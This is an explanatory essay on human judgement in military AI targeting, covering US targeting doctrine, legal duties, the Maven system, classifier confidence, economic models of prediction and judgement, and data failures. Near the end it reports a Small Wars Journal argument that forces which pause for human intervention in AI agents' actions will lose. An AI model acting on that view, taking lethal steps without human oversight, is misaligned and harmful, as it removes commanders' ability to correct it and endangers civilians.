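# Human judgement in military AI targeting and decision-making

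## How armed forces choose targets and where AI enters

Targeting is the work of deciding what to attack, in what order and by what means. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how several armed forces, including those of the United States, Israel, China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, have brought artificial intelligence into that work over the past decade. The software picks out objects in imagery, merges reports from many sensors, and suggests what to hit and which aircraft should do it. Understanding what this changes requires knowing the procedure the software was added to. The United States publishes much of its own procedure, chiefly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

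### One target, from nomination to damage assessment

Suppose an intelligence analyst suspects that a warehouse holds missile parts. The joint force commander, who directs all the services in an operation, has already issued guidance on which kinds of target matter most, how confident staff must be in identifying them, and who may approve what. One of the force's components (air, land or maritime, for instance) nominates the warehouse as a target. Staff open an electronic folder on it, and analysts add location, function, imagery and legal notes until the folder meets a set standard. The warehouse then joins a list of candidate targets.

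Intelligence agencies may next vet the target, checking whether the building does what the analysts think it does. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, commanders should ask for vetting only where the risk of misreading a target is high or the site may also serve civilians, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander does not have to accept the agencies' conclusion.

Every proposed target goes through target validation, which checks that it matches its description and that forces may lawfully attack it. A board or similar body confirms that striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) explains that rules of engagement are orders on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. The board works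 largely from the target folder, so it can miss errors in the folder.

A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if an attack must meet conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the instruction that governed the no-strike list at the time, sets out steps for verifying entries and changing their status.

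Next a specialist, the "weaponeer", works out which munition to use and how many. Trained analysts then estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. They qualify in a five-day course, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). Their estimate informs the decision, but doctrine rules out approving a strike on numbers alone, and cases above a regional command's threshold go to the defence secretary or the president. Critics and the Pentagon disagree about whether there should also be a fixed limit on expected civilian casualties. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a limit nothing forces commanders to discuss what is acceptable, while the Pentagon maintained that its estimates were rigorous and regularly updated.

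Accounts differ on when lawyers become involved. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following the journalist Shashank Joshi, puts legal advice after the weaponeer's work. In the joint doctrine, the commander's legal adviser takes part in both recommendations and decisions. Legal review is probably best understood as recurring advice, which the commander may reject, rather than a single approval step. It also depends on having the staff to provide it. Human Rights Watch criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and for abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm. Olay's *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal functions.

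Staff then merge the components' nominations into one list in order of priority and draw a line where aircraft and munitions will probably run out. The commander approves, amends or rejects the list. After approval, particular units receive orders, and their planners check again that each target is at the location recorded in its folder and still matters. After the strike, analysts study the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

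The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is used against targets that planners already know about. Dynamic targeting is used against targets that emerge during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, such as a launcher that rolls out of a tunnel or a listed target that suddenly becomes reachable. Crews and operations staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess. The legal standard stays the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept a less complete target file if the intelligence still meets operational and legal requirements. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can run nearly the whole sequence, with much less coordination and a shorter approval. The launcher might get only minutes of scrutiny, while the warehouse may have had weeks.

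### The legal duties

Much of this procedure exists to carry out the law of war. The main treaty text on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of one US strike, sets out the attacker's legal duties. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Under that wording, a barracks that has become a clinic counts as a clinic, even if a database still lists it as a barracks.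 Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula converts one into the other, so somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

The duty of feasible precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. What is feasible depends on the time and means available, so people planning a strike on a fixed building must do more than a crew watching a launcher drive away. If there is doubt whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is serving the enemy's military action, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not.

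Lawyers widely regard the Protocol's definition of a military objective and its rule on precautions as customary law, which binds even states that never ratified the Protocol. The United States stood apart on the presumption of protected status. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that this presumption was part of customary law and raised the concern that it could put civilians at greater risk. The 2023 revision reversed that position and, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

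The two rules still differ in wording. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. The American text makes the presumption a "starting point" for good-faith military judgement and does not specify how strong the contrary information must be. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, stressed in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions on good-faith assessments. The lack of a specified threshold matters more when AI is involved, because a label on a screen is also "information available". It is not obvious how much weight one label should have against the presumption.

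### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that years of diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons have drawn attention away from decision support, which may have more influence on the course of wars. They also question the word "support" because some of these systems appear to weaken the human role.

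*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. A program of this older type, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and even their developers may struggle to explain a particular output.

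The two categories differ in who formally acts, regardless of how much thought the person gives the decision. The same image-recognition model could be used in either. US policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One, so the American systems used in the 2026 war with Iran count as decision support.

### What Maven takes in and puts out

The best-known of these systems is the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones and satellites were collecting far more imagery than people could look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew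 after protests by its employees. The data company Palantir took over and built the present platform.

Maven takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications, intelligence databases, public material such as social media posts, and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a figure CSIS cites from the journalist Katrina Manson. The platform combines the data on one map. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each potential target, while blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, comparing time to strike,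 distance and fuel. The user can order the attack from the same screen, watch the result and start on the damage assessment. According to RUSI, AI tools inside the platform also perform or assist with collateral damage estimates.

AI is now used at nearly every stage of targeting, and the gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of over 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The figures above can't support that conclusion, because they count staff and targets,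 whether or not the targets were right. By contrast, Defense One argues that targets in the Iran war came faster than people could validate them.

Since late 2024 Maven has also contained a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that answers in ordinary prose. Until 2026 this was Claude, made by Anthropic. Sources disagree about what the model does. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps to coordinate Maven's other models and does not recommend targets. Klare writes that the combined system produces lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and ranks them by strategic importance. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models help analysts to interpret the enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections.

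The accounts may differ less than they appear to. If an officer types a request for the most important radar sites in a province and gets back an ordered list, the model has served as an interface, but the officer has also, in effect, received a recommendation. It is unclear which company's model does this now. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX then agreed to supply models for classified networks.

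### What a classifier's confidence score means

The models behind the yellow boxes are classifiers, which assign an image, or part of one, to a category. People first label many examples. Maven's training set held at least 4 million images of military objects such as warships. The model predicts a label for each image, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly more accurate. After many rounds, developers test the model on labelled images left out of training.

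A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each label. Suppose its raw scores for one vehicle are 3 for "missile launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". A common method raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. Apart from rounding, these shares always add up to 100%, even if the vehicle is a combine harvester and the model has no such category. A score of 84% means that the image resembles the launchers in the training data much more than it resembles the lorries and buses. It can be used as a probability only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 1,000 labels scored at 90%, a well-calibrated system gets about 900 right, but the analyst cannot tell from the score which 100 or so are wrong.

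The score also does not show whether anyone may attack the vehicle. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that when a classifier reports a tank, an operator can at least check the sensor data. But a language model's plan, or its reading of the enemy's intentions, often cannot be checked against anything beforehand, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

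### Training data and operational data

An AI system used in targeting can fail because of flaws in its training data or its operational data. Training data are the examples the model learned from before deployment. Operational data are the imagery, reports and database entries it receives while in use.

Training data are inadequate when they do not resemble the conditions of the current war. A classifier trained to identify tanks in desert images may miss them in snow or under netting, or may label something else a tank with high confidence. This gap between training conditions and conditions in use is called distribution shift. The usual remedy is to collect new examples, retrain the model and test it again.

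Operational data can be wrong even when the model using them works as designed. For example, a model can pass on an old entry that marks a school as part of a naval base. A preliminary US inquiry found roughly this error in the database behind the Minab school strike of February 2026. Retraining the model would not correct such an entry; someone has to compare it with a recent image and fix it. A high score on a test set does not rule out these errors either, because the test does not check the database.

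Armed forces often have to act on thin or deliberately falsified information, and their aims change as the war changes. By contrast, a firm that uses AI to predict which customers will cancel a subscription learns within weeks whether its predictions were right, and its goal stays much the same. Do these differences make AI harder for armed forces to adopt than it has been for business? Given the conditions armed forces face, who should check a proposed target, against what evidence, and with what power to stop the attack?

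## Why cheaper prediction can make human judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that armed forces will need people more as software does more of the work of targeting. Goldfarb is an economist, and Lindsay is an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer. They published a fuller version of the argument in *International Security* as *Prediction and Judgment* (2021). Their reasoning starts from the economic principle that when one good becomes cheaper, the goods people use alongside it become more valuable.

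### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. For the warehouse that an analyst suspects of holding missile parts, the data are the satellite pictures, the intercepted calls and the database entry. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, which need not concern the future. Here, the missing information is whether the building holds missile parts. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, and so whether the prediction justifies a strike. Action is the strike itself, or the choice to hold fire. Officers know much the same sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

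Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to a fall in the price of bread, which increases demand for butter. Cheaper prediction likewise increases demand for data and judgement, because predictions are only as good as the data behind them and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. Lindsay gives the example of a weather forecast. It provides the chance of rain, but the decision to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying an umbrella all day.

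An exception is when people can state in advance what to do in every case. One act of judgement then covers thousands of cases, and a machine can do the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay illustrate this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead to a single treatment, so a developer could build it into the software. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies by patient, so a doctor has to judge each time.

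How far AI can take over a task therefore depends on how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine these two factors in a table, with an example for each cell.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

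The "automation risk" cell is the most worrying for targeting. The machine has a clear instruction, such as to attack missile launchers, but poor data, so it fires on a bus or friendly troops. In the "teaming" cell, data is plentiful, but people must work hard to guide and check the software, partly because a change in the mission can make the data irrelevant.

Different targeting tasks belong in different cells. Recognising a common type of radar from above may involve plentiful data and a well-defined question. Working out whether a former barracks is now a clinic may depend on one old photograph. A headquarters can also place a task in the wrong cell, because a database with millions of entries looks like plentiful data even if the entry that matters is ten years old.

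### When to strike: a worked example

A decision to strike combines a prediction, the probability p that an object is military, with a judgement about how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose striking a military object has value V, striking a civilian one has value −L, and holding fire has value 0. The expected value of a strike is then pV − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(V + L). If a commander thinks that hitting a civilian object is four times as bad as hitting a military one is good, then L = 4V and the threshold is 0.8.

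Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a building an 84% chance of being military. A strike is worth 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20, so this commander would go ahead. Another commander, who sets L at 9, has a threshold of 0.9 and would hold fire. They have the same prediction, p, and disagree only in their judgement. Commanders have to judge V and L themselves, and more imagery of the building would not reveal either value.

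Rules of engagement are one place where armed forces write down something like L. In an essay about Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay suggests that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more for civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The essay offers little evidence for this claim, but it could be true, because if commanders halve L from 4 to 2, the threshold drops from 0.8 to about 0.67 without any change to the software.

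The same calculation shows how better prediction can make judgement more valuable. Without a classifier, staff might know only that half of all buildings of a certain kind are military. The threshold for striking is about 0.67 if L is 2 and 0.9 if L is 9. Both are above 0.5, so the commander holds fire either way and gains nothing by working out L. A classifier might then sort the buildings into two equal groups, one 85% military and the other 15%. Striking a building in the 85% group is worth 0.55 if L is 2 and −0.50 if L is 9, so the commander now needs to know L.

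But this effect has a limit. If the classifier were always right, the commander would strike when p = 1 and hold fire when p = 0, for any positive V and L. Judgement about how to weigh mistakes therefore matters most when predictions are good enough to act on but still quite often wrong. Even at p = 1, the commander would still have to make a different judgement, about whether a building that is certainly military is worth destroying, given who lives next door.

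This sum alone does not determine whether a strike is lawful. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 buildings, each with p = 0.8. On average it hits 200 civilian buildings, and the total is 800 − (200 × 4) = 0. But the duty of distinction applies to each attack separately, so the 800 correct strikes do not justify the 200 on civilian buildings. A commander also cannot make a strike lawful by choosing a low L. Proportionality applies even when p = 1, because destroying a real missile store may kill people nearby.

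The calculation also leaves out the option of a second look, which the duty of precautions often requires. At p = 0.84 and L = 4, a check that settled the question would prevent an expected loss of 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. That is more than three times the strike's expected value, so the check is worth making unless the delay would be very damaging.

### When judgement takes time

The commander in this example knows V and L from the start. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models decisions in which people must take time to work out such values.

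The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, which pays either R (more than S) or r (less than S). The world is in one of two states: say, the warehouse is in use or it is abandoned. Prediction reveals the state. Judgement reveals whether the risky action would pay R or r in that state. Before any thought, the chance that it pays R is v. Each period of thinking has a probability λ of producing the answer, and each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a factor δ, which is below 1. Agrawal and colleagues combine the two into one measure of how easy judgement is:

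λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

λ̂ is the share of the payoff that remains, on average, after the delay. For example, if there is a 50% chance of finding the answer in each period, and each delay reduces the payoff by 10%, λ̂ is about 0.91.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that people who know nothing more will choose the safe action, so prediction alone is worth nothing. Learning that a warehouse is in use does not help a commander who does not know whether it would be good to strike it in that case. With both prediction and judgement, the commander can learn the state, think only about that state, and strike if the answer is favourable. This is worth λ̂[vR + (1 − v)S], so thinking is worthwhile only if that amount exceeds S.

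To see what this implies, let S = 1, R = 1.8, r = 0 and v = 0.5, with the two states equally likely. There are then three ranges:

- If λ̂ is below about 0.71, judgement is too slow to be worth using. The decision-maker takes the safe action however good the prediction is.
- If λ̂ is between about 0.71 and 0.96, prediction and judgement are complements, so an improvement in one raises the value of the other.
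- If λ̂ is above about 0.96, they are substitutes. Someone who judges this easily can afford to think through both states, and gains less from being told which one is real.

Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. Their proof also requires that judgement not be too easy.

Time pressure makes judgement in targeting more difficult. A crew watching a launcher that will disappear in minutes loses most of the payoff by pausing, so λ̂ falls towards λ, the chance of getting the answer straight away. If that chance is low, better detection won't lead the crew to think harder, and they will fall back on the default. In the model the default is safe, but in war it is often unclear which action is safe, since holding fire may allow the launcher to hit a city. If standing orders make striking the default, a crew without time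 to judge will strike.

### Which kinds of judgement gain

Better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) distinguish between noticing a hidden opportunity, which makes the risky action better than it looked, and noticing a hidden cost, which makes it worse. Without prediction, people choose the safe action, so only a hidden opportunity can change their decision. With good prediction, they choose the risky action more often, and in those cases only a hidden cost can change their decision. Better prediction is therefore a complement to spotting hidden costs and a substitute for spotting hidden opportunities. In targeting, an analyst who notices a playground beside a supposed barracks becomes more valuable, while one who recognises that an ordinary-looking shed is worth hitting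 becomes less so.

For people who are equally good at both, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements only if S − r is greater than 2(R − S). In the strike example, this means that L must be more than twice V, which puts the threshold for striking above two-thirds. The condition holds for a commander with V = 1 and L = 4, but not for one with V = 1 and L = 1.5. The exact figure depends on simplifying assumptions, such as even odds between the good and bad states, but the result suggests that AI raises the value of judgement most in forces that already treat hitting the wrong thing as a serious harm.

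The theory is less helpful for designing the software. In the 2018 paper, better judgement of hidden drawbacks can favour a system that makes more predictions but less reliable ones, because people will catch some of the bad ones. In the 2019 chapter, better judgement makes the accuracy of predictions more valuable relative to their frequency. An armed force could therefore cite this work to support either flagging more buildings or flagging fewer with greater accuracy.

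### Why war differs from business

These models are not specific to war. The link to war comes from *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), which argues that commercial AI works as well as it does because institutions, the shared rules that let people cooperate and trade, supply it with data and settled goals. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and billing because it has standardised maps and records of huge numbers of earlier trips, but it still leaves driving on crowded streets to a human. In another example, described by Georgia Tech in 2022, the mining company Rio Tinto uses self-driving trucks that have good maps and predictable traffic, and need people mainly when something blocks the road.

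AI needs good data and clear judgement alongside it, and both are harder to get in war than in business. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, contrasts the "currencies, contracts, and courts" of commerce with the uncertainty and coercion of war. A business can sue a supplier who sends it false data, but deception is a normal part of war. Wars are also rare and differ from one another, so they are harder to learn from than the similar transactions that businesses repeat every day. Even people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for and which targets are legitimate.

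Lindsay checks this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, clear feedback, and a pattern that does not change quickly. Lindsay thinks that only the condition of tolerance for error is easier to meet in war, and that this does not apply to nuclear operations or hostage rescues. The condition that a task should not require long chains of reasoning or common sense matters less now, because language models can handle a good deal of both. The conditions about feedback and stability have held up better because they depend more on the war and the enemy than on the model.

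Armies are bureaucracies, with doctrine, forms and standard procedures, and Lindsay expects AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of their work. He explains the American use of Maven and Claude in the Iran war the same way, arguing that the United States had spent decades building the organisation that made the software useful. This is plausible, but it makes his argument hard to test, because one can always explain AI's success by saying the task was institutionalised enough and its failure by saying war is chaotic. A fair test would need to measure how institutionalised a task is independently of whether AI succeeded at it.

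### Parnas and the missile shield

Lindsay traces these doubts to a Cold War dispute. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's programme for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. He published the essays he had submitted with his resignation in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

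Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about the characteristics of enemy warheads and decoys, that nobody could check these assumptions before the battle, and that the enemy could change some of the characteristics when it attacked. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions either. Other military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was no more hopeful about AI, which he thought resembled intelligence only superficially.

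The AI pioneer John McCarthy disagreed with Parnas, arguing in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but verification shows that a program meets its specification, and Parnas's complaint was that nobody could write the right specification. Parnas said he would not know what a proof of correctness meant if he had one.

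Parnas's remarks about AI are dated because they concerned programs built from hand-written rules. But his point about unknown targets still holds, since modern classifiers learn from examples of an enemy who may change. His point about repair applies less to decision support, because engineers can fix software between strikes in a campaign that lasts for weeks. It applies most strongly to an autonomous weapon that has to work the first time, in a kind of battle nobody has been able to rehearse.

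### More people, better people or more responsibility?

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war. This could mean that armed forces will need more people or better people, or only that the people they have will carry more responsibility.

The case for more people is the weakest. In the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, Maven let a small team match a far larger targeting cell. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the work has moved elsewhere. They point out that earlier automation created new work in other parts of the decision cycle. Precision weapons, for example, allowed smaller forces but required more complex command and control. The comparison of team sizes also leaves out the engineers and data managers who keep Maven running. Even so, the formal model gives no reason to expect a net increase. In a version with many possible states, Agrawal and colleagues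 speculate that machines will handle the most common cases, because people know what to do in them and can program the answer. Machines may also handle the rarest cases, where nobody can do better than a default rule. People would handle the cases in between, and the effect on employment is unclear.

This also raises a problem for the "human advantage" cell of the table, where Goldfarb and Lindsay put decisions with sparse data and difficult judgement. In the model, people facing such decisions may do no better than follow a default, which a machine can also do. The cell is defensible only if experienced commanders have something better to offer, such as intuition or a knowledge of history. They may, but that needs separate evidence.

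The case that armed forces will need better people is stronger. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the idea of the "strategic corporal" from General Charles Krulak, who argued that the decisions of junior troops can have large political consequences. With AI, they write, such a corporal must be able to read a prediction, assess the data behind it, decide whether acting on it serves the mission, and reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. This describes what armed forces would need, which doesn't mean they will get it. In a labour market, a shortage of good judgement would raise wages for people who have it and attract more of them. But armed forces mostly train and promote their own people, which takes many years. In the meantime, a headquarters can cope with the shortage by using less judgement on each target.

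Such a headquarters would add responsibility and little else. A reviewer with eight hours can spend 48 minutes on each of ten nominations, or less than five minutes on each of a hundred. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show that a rational person with too many decisions will concentrate on those where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest, including some that the person would have decided better. The person keeps formal authority over every decision, but the machine has what economists call real authority over many of them. This can happen even when the person is neither lazy nor biased. David Guthrie, writing for the Australian Army's website The Cove, fears that staff will become validators of AI output instead of thinkers.

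So judgement can become more valuable even as people exercise less of it on each target. Armed forces that want the benefits Goldfarb and Lindsay describe will have to provide training and time for review.

### Models that plan and act

In this argument, AI is a technology of prediction. That description fits a classifier that labels vehicles well, but it less obviously fits a language model that drafts a plan.

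Generative AI is still technically prediction. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and Lindsay counts generative AI as statistical prediction for that reason. But a plan also depends on values, which may come from the officer or the model. When an officer asks a model for the most important radar sites, the ranking depends on what "important" means. If the officer has spelled that out, the model is only filling in missing information. If not, the model's training and instructions determine which factors matter most, and the officer receives a judgement along with the prediction, possibly without noticing.

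Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, M.L.R. Smith thinks that judgement matters more as machine intelligence becomes abundant (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). But he argues that AI can now shape how people interpret their purposes and which alternatives they consider, and he leaves open whether it might eventually exercise judgement itself.

The economists' model assumes that AI cannot learn what a person values. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that AI had no way to do this beyond rudimentary experiments. That is no longer a safe assumption, because developers now routinely train language models to learn people's preferences from their ratings of the models' answers. The 2018 paper anticipated something similar, in which a machine learns from the times a person overrules it and, with enough examples, can predict when that person would object. But a system trained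 on a headquarters' decisions would also learn its mistakes, and would have few examples of rare events. It might learn from thousands of approvals how the headquarters treats bridges, yet have almost no examples of strikes near a dam.

AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, require people to make judgements earlier. An article in Small Wars Journal discusses a paper by the AI company Scale in which people set objectives, define limits in advance and step in when necessary, instead of approving each step. The article argues that even this would be too slow in a war between forces with human-level AI, and predicts that whichever side pauses for human intervention will lose. This scenario is speculative, as no such war has taken place. But under either arrangement, people would have to settle most of the values before the fighting starts, which Goldfarb and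 Lindsay think is very hard to do in war.

Even if a model could predict a commander's values perfectly, one could still argue that a person should decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy a missile launcher, because a person can be held to account. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue instead that people are better than machines at judgement, and their argument weakens as models improve. Accountability is a reason to keep human judgement whatever machines can do, but it gives no reason to think that cheaper prediction makes that judgement more valuable.

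## Scarce, outdated and deceptive data

The strike calculation takes p, the probability that an object is military, as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it from data. The data may cover too few cases, come from the wrong place, have unchecked labels, be out of date, or include things an enemy planted. More training examples help with only some of these problems. Even a classifier trained on excellent data can give misleading results if the objects it is meant to detect are rare.

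### When most buildings are civilian

Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A classifier correctly identifies 95% of the military buildings and 95% of the civilian ones. It flags 95 military buildings and 495 civilian ones as military, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct. If it correctly identifies 99% of each kind, it flags 99 military and 99 civilian buildings, so half of its flags are correct.

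Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given building is military are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the share of military buildings the classifier flags, divided by the share of civilian buildings it flags. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds become 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. The commander from the earlier example, whose threshold is 0.8, needs odds of at least 4 to 1, so the ratio must be at least 396. Even a classifier that flags 99% of military buildings could then wrongly flag at most one civilian building in 400.

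The same classifier would do far better in a garrison town where half the buildings are military, with 95% of its flags correct. Many test sets resemble the garrison town more than the district, because developers collect similar numbers of images for each category. A confidence score that was well calibrated on such a test set would be much too high in an ordinary city.

The classifier is still useful in the district, since it narrows 10,000 buildings to 590 and misses only five military ones. But staff may mistakenly treat the 590 as targets rather than as places to look. A second check that was also right 95% of the time, and made its mistakes independently, would leave about 90 military and 25 civilian buildings. About 78% of those would be military, just short of this commander's threshold. If both checks relied on the same old photograph, the second would add much less.

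### Few cases to learn from

Wars are rare, so there is little data about them. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that this may limit how well AI can predict what happens in combat. Traditional intelligence work can be more valuable in such cases because analysts understand the context better. The report also points out that a large database can hide the shortage. A force can collect enormous numbers of social media posts, but the uprisings it hopes to predict from them number in the hundreds at most. Enemies also conceal their most valuable weapons, which are often few in number.

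Scarce data makes a model hard to test as well as to train. If a model that predicts whether an enemy brigade will withdraw gets 18 of 20 past battles right, it scores 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A commander who needs a success rate above 80% can't tell from this test whether the model is good enough. With 1,800 correct predictions out of 2,000, the interval would shrink to between about 89% and 91%, but nobody has data on 2,000 comparable battles.

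This shortage is worst for predictions about what people will do. Millions of pictures of tanks would not help much in predicting what the brigade will do, because that depends on its commander, who may never have faced the same situation before.

### A new angle or a new landscape

Even a model trained on plenty of data can fail if that data differs from what it encounters in use, a problem called distribution shift. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, included in a December 2021 news round-up by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. They then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force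 intelligence official, said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it put its own success rate at 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

With illustrative values of V = 1 and L = 4, the strike formula gives an expected value of 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 at p = 0.9, and 0.25 − 3 = −2.75 at p = 0.25. A commander who trusted the score would approve a series of strikes that looked worthwhile but did great harm. The commander could not detect the error from the score, because the model produced it from the same misleading resemblance that produced the label.

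The test is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Simpson gave a rough figure in a public talk, without giving the number of images or a breakdown of the errors. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is unclear which caused the errors. The test is also five years old, and since then image recognition has improved a great deal and the supply of military images has grown.

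Detectors are still sensitive to viewpoint, however. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested public object detectors on military footage that had never been public, so they could not have trained on it. The 3,316 frames came from snowy Norway and a milder site in France, and showed people, cars, tanks, howitzers and armoured carriers, some partly hidden by trees. The detectors only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle".

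The best detector scored 29.3% for average precision, a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Average precision is not the share of answers that were right, so this score can't be compared with Simpson's 25%. The score also understates how useful the detectors were, because some boxes failed the overlap test only by leaving out a tank's gun barrel. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest to detect, and no detector reached 10% for them on a stricter version of the measure.

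Liezenga and colleagues then gave the detectors extra training on civilian drone pictures of traffic in Chinese cities. One detector's score for finding military vehicles rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial footage but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on footage shot from the ground. The drone pictures matched the aerial footage's camera angle, but snow may also explain part of the effect, since all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. The researchers conclude that training on military images is "still crucial".

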